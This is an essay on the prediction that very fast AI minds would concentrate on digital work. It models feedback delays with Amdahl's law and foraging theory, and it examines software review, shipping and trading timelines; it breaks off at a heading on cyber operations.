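# Why fast AI agents would gravitate toward purely digital domains

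## What does the prediction say, and where does it come from?

Several writers on artificial intelligence have predicted that minds much faster than human ones would concentrate on work done inside computers, such as software, finance, cyber operations and other information processing. They start from the fact that faster thinking shortens the time a job takes in thought, but not the time spent waiting for concrete to set, cells to divide or a parcel to arrive. The prediction developed between the early 1990s and the mid-2010s, in writing about brain emulation and superintelligence. More recently, people who build AI systems have made a related forecast about their own products.

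### A teacup at ten thousand times human speed

The argument relies mainly on two quantities. The *speed-up factor*, k, is how many times faster than a human a mind does the same thinking. *Subjective time* is time measured by how much thinking a mind can do in it, so one second on the clock amounts to k subjective seconds. Despite the name, subjective time requires no inner experience.

The best-known picture of a large k comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which defines a speed superintelligence as a system that can do everything a human intellect can do, but faster by several orders of magnitude. At k = 10,000, such a mind would read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. If a human friend dropped a teacup, the mind could watch it fall towards the carpet for several hours, with time to order a replacement, read a couple of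 scientific papers and take a nap. "Several hours" is somewhat too long, since a cup that falls one metre lands after about 0.45 seconds, which is 4,500 subjective seconds, or an hour and a quarter.

Bostrom concludes that because the physical world would seem slow to it, "a speed superintelligence would prefer to work with digital objects". It could live in virtual reality and work in the information economy. He makes the point in a single paragraph, where he also suggests that the mind might instead act on matter through very small, and therefore very quick, manipulators.

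The cup is tedious because of its long *feedback loop*, meaning one round of acting, observing the result and deciding what to do next. A *digital domain* is work whose actions and results are both changes of information in computers. Editing a program and running its tests qualifies. So does designing a molecule on a screen, but not testing whether it kills a bacterium. The definition doesn't limit how long a result takes to arrive. An email to a customer is a digital action with a digital result, but the reply still takes as long as the customer takes to write it. Bostrom seems aware of this problem, since he adds that a fast mind might deal mainly with other fast minds and much less with humans.

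He does not explain why digital objects should be less sluggish than cups, but the computer scientist Marcus Hutter had already supplied that step in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012). Hutter treats an agent and its environment as having separate speeds. If both speed up equally, nothing changes from the inside, except that the outside world appears to slow down if the agent can observe it. If only the agent speeds up, it receives less information per unit of its own thinking time. It can think longer about each observation, so its decisions become better reasoned but less well informed, and Hutter suspects that there is a limit to what extra thought can extract from limited information. Speeding up a mind does not speed up a chemical reaction or a harvest. A simulated environment, however, runs on hardware, so better hardware can speed it up along with the mind.

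This holds only where the environment keeps pace. If a mind reaches k = 10,000 while the ordinary programs it uses run no faster than before, a ten-second test run lasts about 28 subjective hours, a much longer wait than in the teacup example.

### How large could k be?

Bostrom also considers a speed-up of a million, which would let a mind do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. The figure has some basis in the relative speeds of neurons and circuits. A neuron fires at most about a thousand times a second, so one second of human thought involves no more than about a thousand firings in sequence. A circuit running at a billion steps per second would finish the same thousand steps in a millionth of a second.

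That estimate assumes that one tick of the circuit's clock does the work of one neural step. If each step took a thousand ticks, k would fall to a thousand. If Anyone Builds It's *How smart could a superintelligence get?* argues that even with roughly that many ticks per step, digital minds on 2025 hardware would be overwhelmingly faster than biological ones, although there is no consensus on how many transistors it takes to simulate a neuron "deciding" whether to fire. These estimates describe what hardware permits, and they do not establish that anyone will build a mind that fast or would find it worth the electricity.

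### Distance and the turn inward

At a speedup of k = 1,000,000, a subjective year passes in about 32 seconds, and light travels 300 metres per subjective second, roughly the speed of a jet airliner. A signal sent halfway round the planet at the speed of light takes 0.067 seconds, or about 18 subjective hours. Bostrom infers that very fast minds that need to talk often, such as the members of a work team, would move into computers in the same building.

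The roboticist Hans Moravec had described the effect two decades earlier in *Pigs in Cyberspace* (Moravec, 1992). He observed that as thought speeds up, more subjective time passes while a message travels between two fixed places, so the places seem to drift apart. This complicates any simple contrast between a fast digital world and a slow physical one, because network connections are physical too. To a mind at this speed, a server on another continent is remote, and the work that suits it best is local as well as digital.

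Some futurists have used the same arithmetic to argue more broadly that development as a whole would turn inward. The amount of thinking a mind can do in a given stretch of clock time grows in proportion to k, so faster minds would forgo more of it during expeditions, construction projects and long journeys. A seven-month flight to Mars would last nearly 600,000 subjective years at a million-fold speed-up. These futurists argue that putting resources into denser and faster computers close at hand would bring benefits far sooner, so civilisation would grow smaller, faster and more compact, and would largely leave space alone.

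The arithmetic is sound, but the conclusion also depends on the assumption that minds discount the future by subjective time, so that a reward 600,000 subjective years away is hardly worth having. A mind with a very long life expectancy, or with goals that concern the state of the universe rather than its own experience, has no obvious reason to discount that way. The argument is also about where a civilisation would grow, which is a different question from what work a fast agent would do on a given day.

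Hutter separates two processes that people making the inward argument tend to conflate. In an *inward explosion*, a fixed amount of matter becomes more efficient computing hardware, until it is the best computer that physics allows per unit of matter. In an *outward explosion*, hardware of fixed efficiency spreads through more and more matter, until it has used up everything within reach. He observed in 2012 that both were under way, since computers were becoming faster and more numerous, and said their future balance would depend on "external constraints". He thought that people had begun to explore virtual worlds more than new physical ones. His reasons, which are unrelated to the speed of thought, were that people can design virtual worlds as they like and that the remaining physical frontiers, the deep sea and space, are expensive.

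Hutter thinks an inward explosion would still need the physical world. In his account, the fast minds supply blueprints, and robots in factories use them to build better computers and machines. Moravec also includes the conversion of undeveloped matter into computing hardware, which he calls the equivalent of manual work and counts as a source of new wealth. He expects competition to shift activity towards computation. As undeveloped territory shrinks, competitors must make finer use of the matter they already have to succeed, and he thinks the finest use of matter is to compute with it.

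### Emulated workers at their desks

The economist Robin Hanson has worked out the most detailed version of the prediction. It concerns the "em", a computer model of a particular human brain, which engineers would build from a fine-grained scan and mathematical models of each type of brain cell. If the scan and models are good enough, the em responds as the original person would. In an interview for io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson expected some ems to do physical jobs, such as assembling and cleaning, in robotic bodies that match the task. He expected most to do desk jobs, such as engineering or finance, in virtual offices.

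Hanson (2016) predicts in *The Age of Em* that a typical em would run at about a thousand times human speed. Two ems at that speed could meet comfortably in virtual reality only if their hardware were within about 15 kilometres of each other. Light covers that distance and back in a ten-thousandth of a second, which they would perceive as a tenth of a second, about the limit of a natural reaction. Physical transport across a city would seem very slow to them, which Hanson expects to favour very local production and strongly discourage space travel. In a talk transcribed by DigitalCast, he adds that most war between em cities would be cyber war, and that ems would leave most of the earth outside their cities to humans.

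Hanson's picture resembles Bostrom's, but Bostrom starts with a fast mind and asks which tasks would suit it, while Hanson starts with the task and asks how fast a mind it needs. In Hanson's world, a mind that runs twice as fast needs hardware that costs about twice as much, so increasing k makes sense only where the extra speed is worth the money. An em that controls a small, fast physical system such as a nano-factory has to be fast, while one that runs a supertanker can be slow and therefore cheaper. Most ems would run near the speed of whatever or whomever they interact with.

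Hanson derives even the figure of a thousand from career length and economic growth rather than from the demands of desk work. He supposes that a brain stays adaptable for perhaps a few subjective centuries, and picks the speed that would fit a career of that length into the time the economy takes to double. He bases his estimate of that doubling time partly on a physical measure, the time factories need to duplicate their own mass. He also doubts that faster thinking alone would do much for economic growth.

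### Three claims inside one word

The claim that fast agents would "gravitate" towards digital work can mean at least three things, and the writers above do not all mean the same one.

The prediction can mean that agents would want digital work, which we call the preference claim. Bostrom makes this claim explicitly, and the only reason he gives is that the material world is slow. He defines a speed superintelligence as just like a human mind except for its speed, so the definition already includes human impatience and he doesn't have to argue for it.

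It can also mean that speed would be most useful in digital work, whatever any agent wants. This is the reading that Hanson's economics supports, because an employer who pays for a thousand-fold speed-up gets little for the money if the mind spends its day waiting for a ship to turn. The inward-turn argument applies the same reasoning to a whole civilisation. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, applies the premise to nearer-term AI. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he writes that powerful AI would absorb information and act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, but that the response time of the physical world or of the software it works with might hold it back. His inclusion of software implies that digital work can be slow too.

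The last claim, about growth, is that AI ability and use will increase first in digital work. This is a forecast about the AI industry by people who work in it. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who has worked on self-driving cars and at OpenAI, explained it in a 2026 podcast interview with Sarah Guo, *Andrej Karpathy on Code Agents AutoResearch and the Loopy Era of AI*. He expects a great deal of change first in digital work, then at the interfaces where sensors and actuators connect computers to the world, and then in physical work, which may be the largest market. He thinks agents will at some point run out of purely digital things to do and will have to run experiments.

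Karpathy gives three reasons: copying and changing bits is vastly faster and cheaper than moving matter, robotics is messy and requires a lot of capital, and computers already hold a large stock of information that nobody has had time to think through properly. Only the first bears on the speed of feedback. Another researcher, Jason Wei, discusses feedback more directly. The notes on his 2025 talk in *Jason Wei — 3 Key Ideas in AI in 2025* give iteration speed and scale as reasons to expect faster progress on digital tasks than on physical ones. They also list two other predictors of fast progress: whether a task is easy for humans and whether data about it is plentiful. Programming is digital and has plentiful data, so its rapid progress cannot by itself show which of these two factors was responsible.

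Hutter explains how acceleration affects an agent's supply of information and describes two directions in which computing can grow, but he does not forecast that agents will prefer digital work or that it will come first.

One of these three claims can be true when another is false. An agent with no feelings about waiting might still be worth most to its owner in software. AI systems might become good at programming first mainly because the internet contains so much code, and loop speed might matter only a little. An agent that did prefer digital objects might still be bought to run a warehouse. Evidence for the growth claim is the easiest to collect, but it therefore tells us very little about what any agent would choose.

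### Emulated people and language models

The older predictions were mostly about people or something close to people. Hanson calls his ems psychologically human. Hutter asks the reader to imagine a virtual world of uploaded human minds, and Bostrom's simplest example is a brain emulation on fast hardware. It makes some sense to say that minds like these could be bored, frustrated or wish to be elsewhere.

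Moravec saw early that programs, unlike human minds, might not need a body. He called a chess program a mind without a body because it works on a compact mathematical description of the position, with no information about the wooden pieces or the opponent across the table. An uploaded human in cyberspace would need a simulated body and surroundings to stay sane, and would move clumsily among programs that handled data directly. Those programs would not be turning to digital work to escape a slow physical world, because they would always have worked in a digital one.

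Today's language models learn by imitating what humans have written, so they are neither emulations nor quite Moravec's programs. Willison (2025) quotes Karpathy's description of them as "ghosts or spirits", fully digital entities that mimic people but did not evolve as animals did, and so are a different kind of intelligence. Applying the emulation literature to current AI is therefore uncertain, especially for the preference claim. A language model that has requested a test run computes nothing further until the result returns, unless the software around it gives it other work. The delay takes time and reduces how much the model can produce, but the model has no obvious equivalent of staring at a teacup for an hour and a quarter.

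The speeds differ too. At the 10 to 100 times human speed that Amodei has in mind, the cup takes 4.5 to 45 subjective seconds to reach the carpet, a wait that would lead few minds to abandon the physical world. Slower processes would give them more reason to do so. An eight-hour laboratory experiment would last 80 to 800 subjective hours, or more than a month at the upper end.

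## How much does slow feedback cost a fast mind?

An eight-hour experiment may last more than a subjective month for a fast mind. How much the mind loses by doing laboratory work also depends on how much of the job is thinking and whether the mind has anything else to do while it waits.

### The gain on a single loop

Suppose that each round of a job takes a human a time T to think through, and that the result of the action then takes a time F to arrive. F is the *feedback delay*, the clock time between an action and a usable result. A human completes the loop in T + F. A mind with speed-up factor k does the same thinking in T/k, but the result takes as long as before, so its loop lasts T/k + F. Dividing the human's time by the fast mind's time gives the gain from speed:

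gain = (T + F) / (T/k + F)

As k grows, T/k shrinks towards zero and the gain approaches its upper limit of (T + F)/F, or 1 + T/F.

If a job requires ten minutes of human thinking per loop, a mind that thinks 1,000 times as fast (k = 1,000) does that thinking in 0.6 seconds.

| Feedback delay | Human's loop | Fast mind's loop | Gain | Ceiling for any k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | 10 minutes | 0.601 seconds | 998 | 600,001 |
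| 1 second | 10 minutes 1 second | 1.6 seconds | 376 | 601 |
| 10 minutes | 20 minutes | 10 minutes 0.6 seconds | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 day | 24 hours 10 minutes | 24 hours 0.6 seconds | 1.007 | 1.007 |

A fast mind gets almost the full benefit of its speed when feedback takes a millisecond, but when feedback takes a day, it finishes only ten minutes sooner than a human would.

A delay starts to matter once it is about as long as the accelerated thinking. In this example that happens at 0.6 seconds, when the gain has already fallen to about 500. The threshold falls as k rises. At k = 10 the mind thinks for a minute per loop, so a one-second delay hardly slows it down, but at k = 1,000,000 the same delay takes up nearly the whole loop. Raising k from 1,000 to 1,000,000 therefore lifts the gain only from 376 to 600 when the delay is one second, but from 998 to about 375,000 when it is one millisecond.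 The case for digital work gets stronger as the mind gets faster, provided that digital results arrive in milliseconds.

In this model, the benefit of speed depends on the ratio of thinking time (T) to feedback time (F), not on whether the job is physical. Speed can therefore still help with physical work that requires a great deal of planning before each action. If a human would think for eight hours before a ten-minute test, a mind that thinks 1,000 times as fast (k = 1,000) completes the loop about 47 times as fast.

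### Amdahl's law

Computer designers know this formula as a form of Amdahl's law. Amdahl (1967) was arguing against the view that the future of computing lay in connecting many processors. About 40 per cent of the instructions in production runs went on what he called data management housekeeping, which seemed to have to run in sequence, so extra processors would not speed it up. He thought a dedicated machine might halve that share but was very unlikely to cut it by two-thirds. Housekeeping alone would therefore limit a parallel machine to between five and seven times the speed of a sequential one.

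Amdahl's paper contains no equations, but the usual modern statement is that if a share p of a job's original time speeds up by a factor k, the whole job speeds up by 1/((1 − p) + p/k). In the human's loop, thinking takes up a share T/(T + F) of the time, and waiting for results corresponds to Amdahl's housekeeping. Substituting T/(T + F) for p gives the gain above.

Amdahl concluded that work on parallel speed is wasted unless sequential speed improves by nearly as much. For a fast mind, that means shortening the feedback time F along with the thinking time T/k. Hutter described this condition when he gave the agent and its environment separate speeds.

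*The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation*, an essay on fast minds, applies the law to a room from the anime *Dragon Ball Z*. A year passes inside for each day outside, a 365-fold speed-up, and nobody inside can communicate with the outside world until the door opens. Google could send in its Android programmers and have a year's worth of patches the next day. But its staff would still have to test the new features in real conditions, review them, update the infrastructure and send the result to customers. The essay's rule of thumb is "The more concrete a field, the less the benefit." A team in the room could read papers about rats or work on a haircutting robot, but it could not run a clinical trial or give anyone a haircut.

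The essay also considers people who work with ever faster software. As the software takes less time, the human's share of the total approaches 100 per cent, and the person becomes the part most worth replacing. The same pressure applies to any slow step in the loop. If a company's agents spend most of the day waiting for a manager's approval or a slow machine, the company has a reason to drop the approval or buy a faster machine.

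Amdahl's law assumes that the size of the job is fixed, which is questionable. In a note printed with a 2007 reprint of Amdahl's paper, Justin Rattner of Intel observes that the sequential share can become negligible when the problem grows along with the machine. A fast mind could likewise enlarge the thinking part of its job by reasoning longer about each result. For example, an engineer might need twenty tests to fix a fault, each with ten minutes of thought and a ten-minute delay. A human would take 6 hours 40 minutes, and a mind working the same way at k = 1,000 would take 3 hours 20 minutes. But the mind could spend eight subjective hours planning each test, which would take 29 seconds of clock time. If that planning reduced the number of tests to five, the mind would finish in about 52 minutes. That is 7.6 times as fast as the human, compared with a limit of 2 in the simple model.

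The five is an invented number. Extra thought can replace a test when existing knowledge already implies the answer. The limit Hutter suspected presumably lies where the answer depends on a fact nobody has observed, since thought can't replace a test there. The simple formula therefore understates the value of speed in well-understood fields, by an amount that can't be calculated from T and F.

### Which jobs are worth taking

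Speed also changes which of two tasks is more worthwhile. Under *blocked waiting*, a mind can do nothing else of value until its result arrives. Such a mind might choose between a digital loop with a one-second delay and a physical loop with a ten-minute delay, each requiring ten minutes of thought at human speed. At that speed, the physical loop takes about twice as long, so it has to produce about twice as much value to be equally attractive. For a mind 1,000 times faster (k = 1,000), the physical loop takes 600.6 seconds and the digital loop takes 1.6, so the physical loop has to produce about 375 times as much value.

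| Speed-up factor | Payoff at which the physical loop breaks even |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 times the digital payoff |
| 10 | 11 times |
| 100 | 87 times |
| 1,000 | 375 times |
| No limit | 600 times |

The middle rows cover the range that Amodei expects for powerful AI, and the required premium is already large there.

Ecologists have modelled this kind of choice in animals. *Optimal foraging* (Charnov, 1976) models the diet of a predator that meets its prey at random, and compares the predictions with the behaviour of a mantid, *Hierodula crassa*. *Putting Ecology Back into Optimal Foraging Theory* (Green, 1989) describes the version in Stephens and Krebs's 1986 monograph. Each type of prey yields energy e and takes handling time h, and an animal that maximises its long-run average energy intake should rank prey by e/h. For a blocked mind, the payoff of a loop corresponds to e and the length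 of the loop to h.

A higher k shortens the handling time of quick prey far more than that of slow prey, so it can reverse their ranking. Suppose the physical loop yields 50 times the reward of the digital one. At human speed, the physical loop yields 25 times as much reward per minute. At k = 1,000, the digital loop yields 7.5 times as much per minute as the physical one. Their rates are equal at a k of about 53.

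The mind should sometimes take the physical job even though it ranks second. In the model, a forager takes a less profitable type of prey whenever its e/h exceeds the average rate that the better types provide, counting the time spent searching for them. Green notes that this decision depends on how common the better prey is, not on how common the poorer prey is. If our mind at k = 1,000 has to search for more than about ten seconds per digital job, or nearly three subjective hours, it should accept physical work as well. A fast mind ignores slow work only while quick work is plentiful, and Karpathy expects agents to run out of purely digital things to do.

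*Foraging Theory* (Stephens, 1990) reports mixed evidence that this theory describes real foragers. Of 125 studies of the prey model and a companion model, only 11 unambiguously matched the quantitative predictions, although most were not designed to test them. The general prediction that animals favour more profitable prey did much better, and even a hostile reviewer found support for it in over 75 per cent of the relevant studies. The prediction that an animal should either always or never take a given type of prey consistently failed, since real animals sometimes take poorer prey. If artificial agents resemble them, an increase in k would make physical work rarer without eliminating it.

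Charnov's mantids behaved as his model predicted, but he argued that several other explanations remained open and that energetic efficiency might be only one of several factors. Similarly, an agent that spent nearly all its time on software would fit the rate-maximising account without confirming it.

### A thousand jobs at once

The prey model assumes that an animal cannot search while it handles prey. That is reasonable for a mantid holding a fly, but a mind that has started a ten-minute chemical reaction can think about something else. *Interleaving*, or working on other tasks while the results of earlier actions are pending, greatly changes the calculation.

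In each loop, the mind works for T/k and then waits F for feedback. To stay busy during the wait, it needs 1 + kF/T independent tasks. With ten minutes of human thought (T), a ten-minute delay (F) and a speedup of k = 1,000, that comes to 1,001 tasks. The mind spends 0.6 seconds on each and returns to the first just as its result comes in. One-second delays would require three tasks, and one-day delays about 144,000.

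A mind with enough tasks to switch between completes a loop every 0.6 seconds, whatever the delay. Physical loops then take no more of its time than digital ones, so the 375-fold difference disappears. Equipment becomes the limit, because a thousand reactions in progress need about a thousand reaction vessels and probably a similar number of robots to tend them. If the mind has only ten robots, it completes ten loops every ten minutes, so it is busy for 1 per cent of the time and can spend the rest on software.

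By this arithmetic, fast minds look well suited to large-scale physical work. A human who thinks for ten minutes per loop can keep up with only two such tasks, so one mind at k = 1,000 could replace a thousand human supervisors. The owner of a large enough robot fleet would have good reason to hire it.

*The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* counts the freedom to switch tasks among the main advantages that an emulated brain would have over a person shut in the time chamber. It compares this to manufacturers putting several cores on a chip when processor clock speeds stopped rising. If a single job can't go any faster, the alternative is to run many at once. Switching adds overhead, since the system has to store and later reload the state of every suspended task, but that overhead has little to do with the 600-second wait.

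### When each step needs the last result

Interleaving tasks lets a mind finish more feedback loops per day, but each loop still takes just as long. That delay matters when each step depends on the result of the previous one.

Suppose a chemist is refining a material over twenty rounds. Each batch takes a day to cure, and the chemist thinks for ten minutes about each result before mixing the next batch, so the work takes 20 days, 3 hours and 20 minutes. A mind at k = 1,000 would finish in 20 days and 12 seconds. A thousand robots would not help, because each batch depends on the result of the previous one. A debugging session with twenty dependent steps, one-second test runs and the same ten minutes of human thought per step would take a human about 3 hours 20 minutes and the fast mind 32 seconds.

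Whether interleaving can make up for slow feedback depends on how many of a project's steps must happen in sequence. With enough equipment, screening a thousand unrelated compounds takes hardly longer than screening one. Twenty rounds of refinement take at least twenty delays, because each round depends on the result of the previous one.

A fast mind can partly avoid this delay by running later experiments before it knows which ones it will need. If each test takes a day and has two possible outcomes, a chain of ten tests contains 1,023 possible experiments. A mind with that many robots could run them all on the first day, use the ten results it needed, and discard the other 1,013, finishing in one day instead of ten. But the number of experiments roughly doubles with each extra step, so a chain of twenty would need more than a million. The number grows even faster when tests have more than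 two possible outcomes, as most real ones do. The method also fails when a step acts on the physical product of the step before. For example, a farmer cannot measure how a field responds to its second crop until the first has grown in it.

Digital work can also contain chains like this, and some of the steps are slow. A team that has to see how customers react to a product before it decides on the next version must wait for those customers, and faster programming will not make them react sooner.

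### Why not just wait?

Jacob Cannell was one of the futurists who argued that fast civilisations would turn inward. Commenters on his *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence* (2011) objected that he was treating AIs as impatient people. One wrote that an AI whose goals require it to deal with the outside world can "simply wait as long as it takes", and that an uploaded human need not always run at top speed. Another suggested that a mind travelling to Alpha Centauri could slow itself down until the trip seemed acceptably short. A third said that if they were bored by watching a bullet cross a room, they would sleep for a few milliseconds and let the processor do something useful.

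Several commenters brought up the paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical AI that cares only about how many paperclips exist. One wrote, "One day is one day, whether or not it feels like a century." The AI's goal doesn't include how long a wait feels.

These replies rebut the argument from felt impatience, which undercuts Bostrom's version of the preference claim because it has no other support. Cannell largely accepted the point. He answered that his case had always been about economic returns, and he offered to delete a sentence about how long interstellar travel would take subjectively. He also agreed that fast thinking slows the subjective return on better computers and on starships by the same factor, so it does not change which pays off sooner. His revised argument compares growth rates in clock time and no longer depends on k.

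However, an agent can turn down slow work without disliking the wait. Sutlief, Walters and colleagues (2025), in *The value of initiating a pursuit in temporal decision-making*, derive how an agent would value delayed rewards if it only maximised its average rate of reward. They find that it would discount them in a pattern that economists and psychologists have often read as irrational impatience in humans and animals. The discount comes from what the agent could earn elsewhere and from how its time divides between the pursuit and everything else. If the agent could earn nothing elsewhere, it would have much less reason to hurry.

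When a computer-based mind waits for feedback, its hardware can sit idle. At k = 1,000, a blocked mind uses its processor for 0.1 per cent of the time with ten-minute delays, against 37.5 per cent with one-second delays. Someone has to pay for the idle time unless another program can use it. The operator can pause the mind and lend out its processor, which is interleaving done by the operator instead of the mind. In the chemist's case, even a mind that is content to wait gets its answer from the twenty batches on the twentieth day, which may be too late if a competitor is working on the same material or a patient needs the drug.

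Running slower is the most interesting of the commenters' suggestions because it saves money and adds very little time. With a ten-minute delay, cutting k from 1,000 to 10 lengthens the loop by only about 10 per cent. If hardware costs rise in proportion to speed, as Hanson assumes, the slower mind is a hundred times cheaper to run.

The best speed for a mind that stays switched on while it waits is the one that minimizes the cost of each loop. Let c be the cost per second of running a mind at human speed, so that a mind at speed k costs ck, and let w be the cost per second of everything else the job ties up, such as the rent on a robot. A loop with T seconds of human-speed thought and a feedback delay of F seconds then costs (ck + w)(T/k + F), which is lowest when k equals the square root of wT/(cF). If the rest of the job costs 100 times as much per second as a human-speed mind, and each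 loop needs ten minutes of human thought, the best k is about 7,700 for millisecond delays, 245 for one-second delays, 10 for ten-minute delays and 0.8, slower than a human, for one-day delays. Physical jobs would still go to digital minds, but to cheap, slow ones. This fits Hanson's expectation that most emulated workers would run near the speed of whatever they deal with.

The result changes if the mind can pause for free while it waits. Its owner then pays only for the thinking, which costs the same at any speed because a mind that runs twice as fast costs twice as much per hour but needs half as many hours. A fast mind would therefore cost no more than a slow one to oversee a day-long experiment, though it would finish hardly any sooner.

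## How fast are the feedback loops in digital work?

Delays in digital work range from milliseconds, which let a fast AI agent use its speed, to days, which leave it waiting. A stock exchange can return a price in less than a millisecond, but a colleague who has to approve a new program may take days to look at it.

Digital work has two kinds of feedback loop. An *inner loop* ends when a computer returns a result, such as a passed test, a quoted price or a server response. An *outer loop* ends when someone learns whether the work achieved its purpose, such as whether customers use the program or the trading strategy makes money. One outer loop may contain thousands of inner ones, and fast inner loops help only to the extent that their results predict the outer loop's result.

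### Software: seconds to test, days to merge

Programmers' edit, build and test loops are short by human standards, but many take far longer than a millisecond. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) timed routine jobs with the latest version of Bun, his program for running and testing JavaScript code. Checking and compiling code took 0.89 seconds, one build took 1.65 seconds and another took 13. A few of Bun's own tests take more than a minute. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, typically took 0.46 seconds to start.

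At k = 1,000, the 0.89-second job lasts 15 subjective minutes and the 13-second build lasts more than three and a half hours. At the 10 to 100 times human speed that Amodei expects, the build lasts 2 to 22 minutes, which is tolerable.

The outer loop is much slower wherever a person has to approve the change. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of pull requests, or proposed code changes, that each engineer merged per month. Doubling took ten months. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Under their strictest controls, the researchers attribute a rise of about 1.5 times to AI. They are more confident in the direction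 of the effect than in its size, because developers chose when to start using the tools.

The company's total number of pull requests tripled while its pool of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to check. The time from a change's first commit (a saved piece of work) to its merge rose through 2025. At the peak, the slowest tenth of changes took more than about 66 hours, which is nine subjective months at k = 100. Among changes that drew a written comment from a human reviewer, the slowest tenth took more than about 114 hours.

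Those totals include some of the time spent writing code, but AI did not slow the writing. Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-authored took slightly less time than others to reach submission, but about 20 per cent longer to go from first human review to merge, even after the researchers controlled for author, month and size of change.

Merging sped up again in early 2026, mainly because people reviewed less. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39 to 21 per cent. Automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Changes that a reviewer commented on still took longer to merge than before the boom. Amdahl's law explains the pressure to cut review, because slow steps limit the overall pace once the others speed up. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found a similar pattern in open-source projects,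 where most pull requests written jointly by a human and an AI closed without explicit review, and those from contributors with little or no ownership of the code merged in under a day on average.

It is hard to tell whether skipping human review harmed the company. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes, and AI-authored work did not need disproportionately many follow-up fixes. But those measures miss outages, undetected defects and code that is difficult to maintain. If human review used to catch faults that show up only months later, skipping it made approval faster without shortening the outer loop.

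### From code to users

After a code change is merged, it still has to reach users. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who started using an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

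| Output per developer | Level after adopting AI, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times (up 180 per cent) |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times (up 50 per cent) |
| Releases | 1.3 times (up 30 per cent) |

Demirer and colleagues explain the decline with a model in which every stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for missing human attention. Suppose that a stage starts with one unit of incoming work, x, and one unit of human effort, h, and that both carry equal weight. Its output is then

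(½x⁻³ + ½h⁻³)^(−1/3)

where the exponent comes from the elasticity, since 1 − 1/0.25 = −3. Doubling x raises output by 21 per cent. Raising x without limit raises it by only 26 per cent. The equal weights are an illustration, but any weights that give human effort a share produce a ceiling.

These counts do not measure how long anybody waited. A count of releases also misses any increase in the number of changes each release contains. App store data provide a check on that. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025 in most of the four marketplaces the economists examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of them. Either the additional apps are not much good, or people need time to discover them. Only the second explanation involves slow feedback, and the data cannot separate the two.

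### A million checks in place of a user

Good tests can make the outer loop short. In May 2026 Sumner used Claude to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, but he describes the process in unusual detail.

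The translation was meant to make the new program behave like the old one, and Bun's test suite already described that behaviour in more than a million checks. The suite was written in a third language, so it ran on the new code without changes. Such a suite is a *verifier*, a procedure that judges whether an attempt succeeded. Because it covered nearly everything the project was meant to achieve, most of the outer loop became an inner loop.

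At the peak, about 64 copies of Claude worked at once. After they translated the files, the compiler listed about 16,000 errors, which the copies divided among themselves. Two other copies tried to find mistakes in each batch of fixes. The copies then worked through the failing tests. Two days after the first full run on the project's test servers, the number of failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23.

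Even here, feedback took much longer than milliseconds. The servers ran tests on 135 versions of the code, roughly one an hour over the last week. Many agents sharing one computer also delay each other's feedback. A single slow file search could freeze the machine's disk for minutes, and Sumner had to forbid slow commands, including the compiler, while the agents were writing.

The tests did not catch everything. Sumner lists 19 faults the translation introduced, most of them from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. He merged the new version on 14 May, and Claude Code began using it on 17 June. Willison (2026) checked his own copy of Claude Code in July and found an unreleased version of Bun inside, while Bun's latest official release still dated from 12 May. General release took more than two months, compared with 11 days for the test results.

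Few projects start with such a complete description of success. A team can use automated tests to check whether a new product crashes, but not whether anyone wants it.

### Finance: quick trades, slow evidence

High-frequency trading firms can react to a new price in microseconds, so placing an order is one of the few digital feedback loops that even a very fast mind would find quick. Finding out whether a strategy works takes much longer, because luck and skill are hard to tell apart over short periods.

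The time it takes to tell whether a trading strategy works can be roughly estimated from its *Sharpe ratio*, S, which is its average yearly return above that of a safe asset, divided by the standard deviation of those yearly returns. If the returns are independent from year to year, then after n years the average is typically S√n standard errors above zero. Two standard errors is a common minimum for taking a result seriously, and reaching it takes 4/S² years, however fast the trader thinks. A strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1, which is respectable for a fund, needs four years, and one with a ratio of 0.5 needs sixteen. A firm that places huge numbers of small, nearly independent bets might reach a ratio of 10, and would then need about two weeks.

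A trader can shorten the wait by testing strategies on past prices, since a computer can replay decades of them in seconds. But there is only one price history to test on, so the more strategies an agent tries, the more evidence it needs for each. If a fast agent tries 1,000 worthless strategies, about 23 will show returns more than two standard errors above zero by luck. To keep the chance of even one false success to about 5 per cent, the agent has to require about 3.9 standard errors. A strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1 then needs fifteen years of data instead of four.

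Even a long record can mislead. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, a paper for the Kansas City Fed's 2026 Jackson Hole symposium, the economist Markus Brunnermeier imagines a trading system that learns from decades of falling interest rates. Holding long-term bonds was profitable throughout that period, so the system may come to hold them for their own sake and continue after rates turn. Testing the system on data from those decades would not reveal the mistake.

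Brunnermeier also expects AI agents to adapt to announced policies faster and more thoroughly than people do, which would make economic relationships estimated under one policy less reliable under the next. He is describing an extreme scenario rather than measured behavior. If he is right, faster traders would make data outdated sooner, which could make strategies harder to validate.

### Cyber operations: hours to find, weeks to fix

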